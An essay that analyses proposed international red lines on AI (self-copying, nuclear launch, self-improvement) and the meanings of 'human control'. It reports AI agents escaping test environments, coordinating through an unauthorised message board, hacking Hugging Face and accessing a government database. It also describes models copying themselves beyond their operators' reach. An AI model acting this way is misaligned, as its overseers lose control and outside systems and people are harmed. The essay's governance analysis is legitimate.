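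Companies routinely run many copies of each AI model, and AI agents routinely start other agents to share a task. The relevant distinction for a limit on copying is whether the operators can still shut down every copy, and this distinction is fairly sharp.

The IDAIS wording would put the line much earlier, because it forbids AI that is merely *able* to copy itself without approval. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models could copy themselves in at least half of their trials. The researchers had told the models to do this, on a computer the researchers controlled. The models had therefore crossed the IDAIS line, or come very close to it, while still under human control.

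Companies have little to gain from a model they cannot switch off, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group might want one, because hacking software that spreads by itself is hard to remove.

Detection is a bigger problem. A runaway copy could stay hidden, and even if investigators found it, they might not be able to tell whether the model had copied itself or a person had copied it. Developers of open-weight models already let anyone download them, and nobody can recall the copies. The forbidden act could therefore leave much the same evidence as a lawful one, as when Syria used chlorine, which it could lawfully possess, as a weapon.

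This candidate has something close to a shared event. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people 19 times during ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

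Officials have begun to treat escape from a test as a line in itself, although it is different from making copies that nobody can stop. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, telling the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful". OpenAI's agents had already escaped a test when he spoke, so they were too powerful by that standard.

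### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Limit | Recognisable | Sharp break | Visible when crossed | Little use just beyond | Not routinely crossed | Event or tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear explosion | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| No superintelligence | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| No recursive self-improvement | No | No | No | No | Disputed | No |
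| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes |
| No weapons that choose human targets | Yes | Partly | Hardly | No | Disputed | Partly |
| No AI that copies itself beyond its operators' reach | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Partly |

The limits on nuclear launch and self-copying come closest to "no nuclear explosion" in salience. Both might hold more because hardly anyone wants to do what they forbid than because of their wording. Neither would restrict how capable AI becomes.

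### Do the published lists converge?

Published lists of AI red lines allow a rough version of Schelling's matching exercise, in which people win a prize only if they all write down the same limit.

More than 300 prominent people have signed the *Global Call*, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese computer scientists. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign offers ten examples, on topics such as nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and self-replication, but endorses none of them.

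The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a workshop that asked 76 experts from 16 countries, including officials and staff of leading AI companies, which risks nobody should ever permit. The workshop was one of six that its organisers held in five countries. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

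The agreement is encouraging, but it does not meet Schelling's test, in which people must choose the same answer without communicating. The workshops shared organisers, and this one built explicitly on an earlier meeting, so the participants were not answering in isolation. They also agreed on topics rather than limits. Two governments that each picked one of the six areas at random would match 17 per cent of the time. If both picked "loss of control", they would still have to choose between banning self-improvement, self-copying, superintelligence and AI that nobody can shut down.

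By September 2026 campaigners more clearly favoured a limit on recursive self-improvement. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September, urged governments to limit it "until it can be done safely". Twenty-two organisations had signed within four days. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), also published on 24 September, demanded a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, self-improvement in particular. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called for immediate limits on self-improvement on 28 September.

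Aguirre and Brakel both work for the Future of Life Institute, which signed the statement, and two of the three groups behind the statement also run the *Global Call*. These people and groups could easily have coordinated, yet their demands range from a limit to a halt, while Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence itself. The word "until" adds a further dispute because somebody has to judge when self-improvement has become safe, whereas the test ban has no such condition.

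Campaigners have also converged on a limit on self-improvement, the candidate that does worst in the table. They chose it because they consider self-improvement especially dangerous. That is a sensible reason to prioritise it, but it does not make the limit easy to recognise. The statement proposes turning the companies' own limits into "a common, independently verified threshold". Negotiators could agree on such a threshold even if it were not salient, but they would have to build it from company thresholds that differ and keep changing.

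A proper version of Schelling's exercise would be cheap to run. Researchers could ask officials from Washington, Beijing and other capitals to each write down one limit on AI, trying to match the others' answers without consulting them. If most of the American and most of the Chinese officials wrote "no AI nuclear launch", that would be better evidence of salience than another thousand signatures.

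### What governments said in 2026

Governments have found it easier to agree on a phrase than on a limit. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories wanted mandatory testing before companies deploy a model and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also raised the possibility of an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not specify the thresholds.

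The first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. By 24 September, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed, according to the *Statement on RSI 2026*.

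The United States, China, Russia, Britain, India and Japan were not among the first signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was also absent. Schwab and colleagues treat the United States and China as the only countries with frontier developers, so none of the first signatories could regulate such a developer at home, though they could still keep its products out of their markets.

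Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme" that his country "totally rejects", Global Times reported. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

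China took a different position. Fu Cong said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, objected to exclusive technology blocs and called for early agreement on a global framework. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* had described this body as a proposal, but by September Fu presented it as established. According to People's Daily Online's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he told the Council in November that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or drive escalation. China has not named a limit on developing AI that it would accept in exchange for an American one.

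American opposition is a bigger obstacle to some limits than to others. The United States observed the ban on gas in the Second World War without ratifying the treaty behind it. It could keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions in the same way, with no new institution. Washington has also accepted narrow arrangements. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a limited American deal with China on AI incidents, and Segerie noted that in 2025 Trump offered to pioneer an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. A limit on self-improvement would be much harder for the administration to accept, because other countries could check it only by inspecting American companies.

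France pursued its own initiative. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, governments declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed a companion text, the Paris Call, and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, the French safety group that helps run the *Global Call*, thought the Paris Call was too weak.

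### What does "human control" require?

Norway's leaders and China's ambassador can both endorse human control because the phrase has several meanings, which would require very different things in practice.

| What a person must do | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | An officer confirms every strike | The officer has no time to check and always agrees |
| Be able to stop the system | An operator can recall a drone | Nobody notices the problem in time |
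| Set the goal and the boundaries | A commander specifies an area and a type of target | The machine decides who fits the description |
| Answer for the results | A company is liable for what its model does | Nobody is watching when the model acts |

Approving each action, which sounds like the strictest meaning, becomes less strict as the number of actions grows. An officer who has an hour to review 360 proposed targets can spend ten seconds on each. In AI research, if agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, ten people working eight hours can check only 320. The company must then slow the agents down, hire more people or let most experiments through unread.

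The Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms fit the second meaning. So does one of the examples in the *Global Call*, a ban on AI that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of it. A shutdown mechanism is easier to demonstrate than good judgement, but it is useful only if someone knows when to use it.

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had lost control in the first sense, because nobody had approved what the agents did. If its staff could still have shut the agents down, it had kept control in the second sense. A government could therefore pick the meaning that suited it, either to call the episode a breach or to protect the company by denying that it was one.

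The vagueness allowed more than 27 leaders to sign within days, including the foreign minister of Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2. Vagueness also helps outside government. Trade unions, Christian leaders and progressive Democrats all support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which aims to keep humans in charge of AI. These groups would probably struggle to agree on what the operator of an attack drone must do.

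As with the Chemical Weapons Convention, drafters could give the phrase "human control" a clear core and leave the edges vague. They could agree, for example, that a named person must order any nuclear launch and choose any human target, while each government decides what the phrase means in hospitals or banks.

### Can governments make a limit salient?

Supporters of AI red lines can point out that salience can grow through repetition, as it did while the tradition of nuclear non-use was forming. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly in 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A leader who keeps hearing that humans must decide when to kill may eventually find it embarrassing to argue otherwise.

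Law can help make a limit salient by supplying a ready-made rule, as the Geneva Protocol did for gas. So far, AI law mainly supplies rules about use. In 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they studied were legally binding. These laws may gradually make "no social scoring" familiar, but they do much less for "no self-improving AI".

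A shocking event could make a limit salient faster. Researchers at Chatham House, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, think that serious global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments have institutions to build on. A mild version of such a crisis occurred in the summer of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. But people drew different conclusions. Türk wanted the line drawn at escape, Aguirre wanted licences, liability and a halt to self-improvement, and the leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement wanted better testing. Hiroshima had left much less doubt about which act to avoid. A worse AI disaster might produce a clear limit, but probably on whatever had caused it. An epidemic started with AI's help, for instance, would create pressure for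 rules on biology.

Sceptics reply that AI is too continuous and too useful for a line to form. *Smokey, this is not 'Nam*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress comes from many small and uneven improvements, and that a model can ace the available tests long before it poses an extreme danger. A line based on the tests would then come too early, and people might learn to ignore it. Companies have already ignored one line, which the Future of Life Institute proposed in a March 2023 open letter asking them to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Famous people signed the letter, and the request was about as simple as a limit on development can be.

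The sceptics have the better case on limits to development, but their case is weaker on limits to particular acts, because an act can be distinct even when the technology behind it improves smoothly. Governments treat even the smallest nuclear weapon as different in kind from a conventional bomb. Either a person ordered a missile launch or nobody did, however capable the software is. But Miotti and Segerie fear systems so capable that a ban on a few acts would not contain them, and the more recognisable limits would do little to stop anyone from building such systems.

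Governments might be able to create a sharp break by law where the technology has none, as they did at the 38th parallel in Korea. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release. Whether a developer has a licence is a yes-or-no question that an inspector could answer in minutes, and "no unlicensed development" is easy to understand. But regulators would first have to decide which systems need a licence, and a compute threshold would probably be the most practical way to do that.
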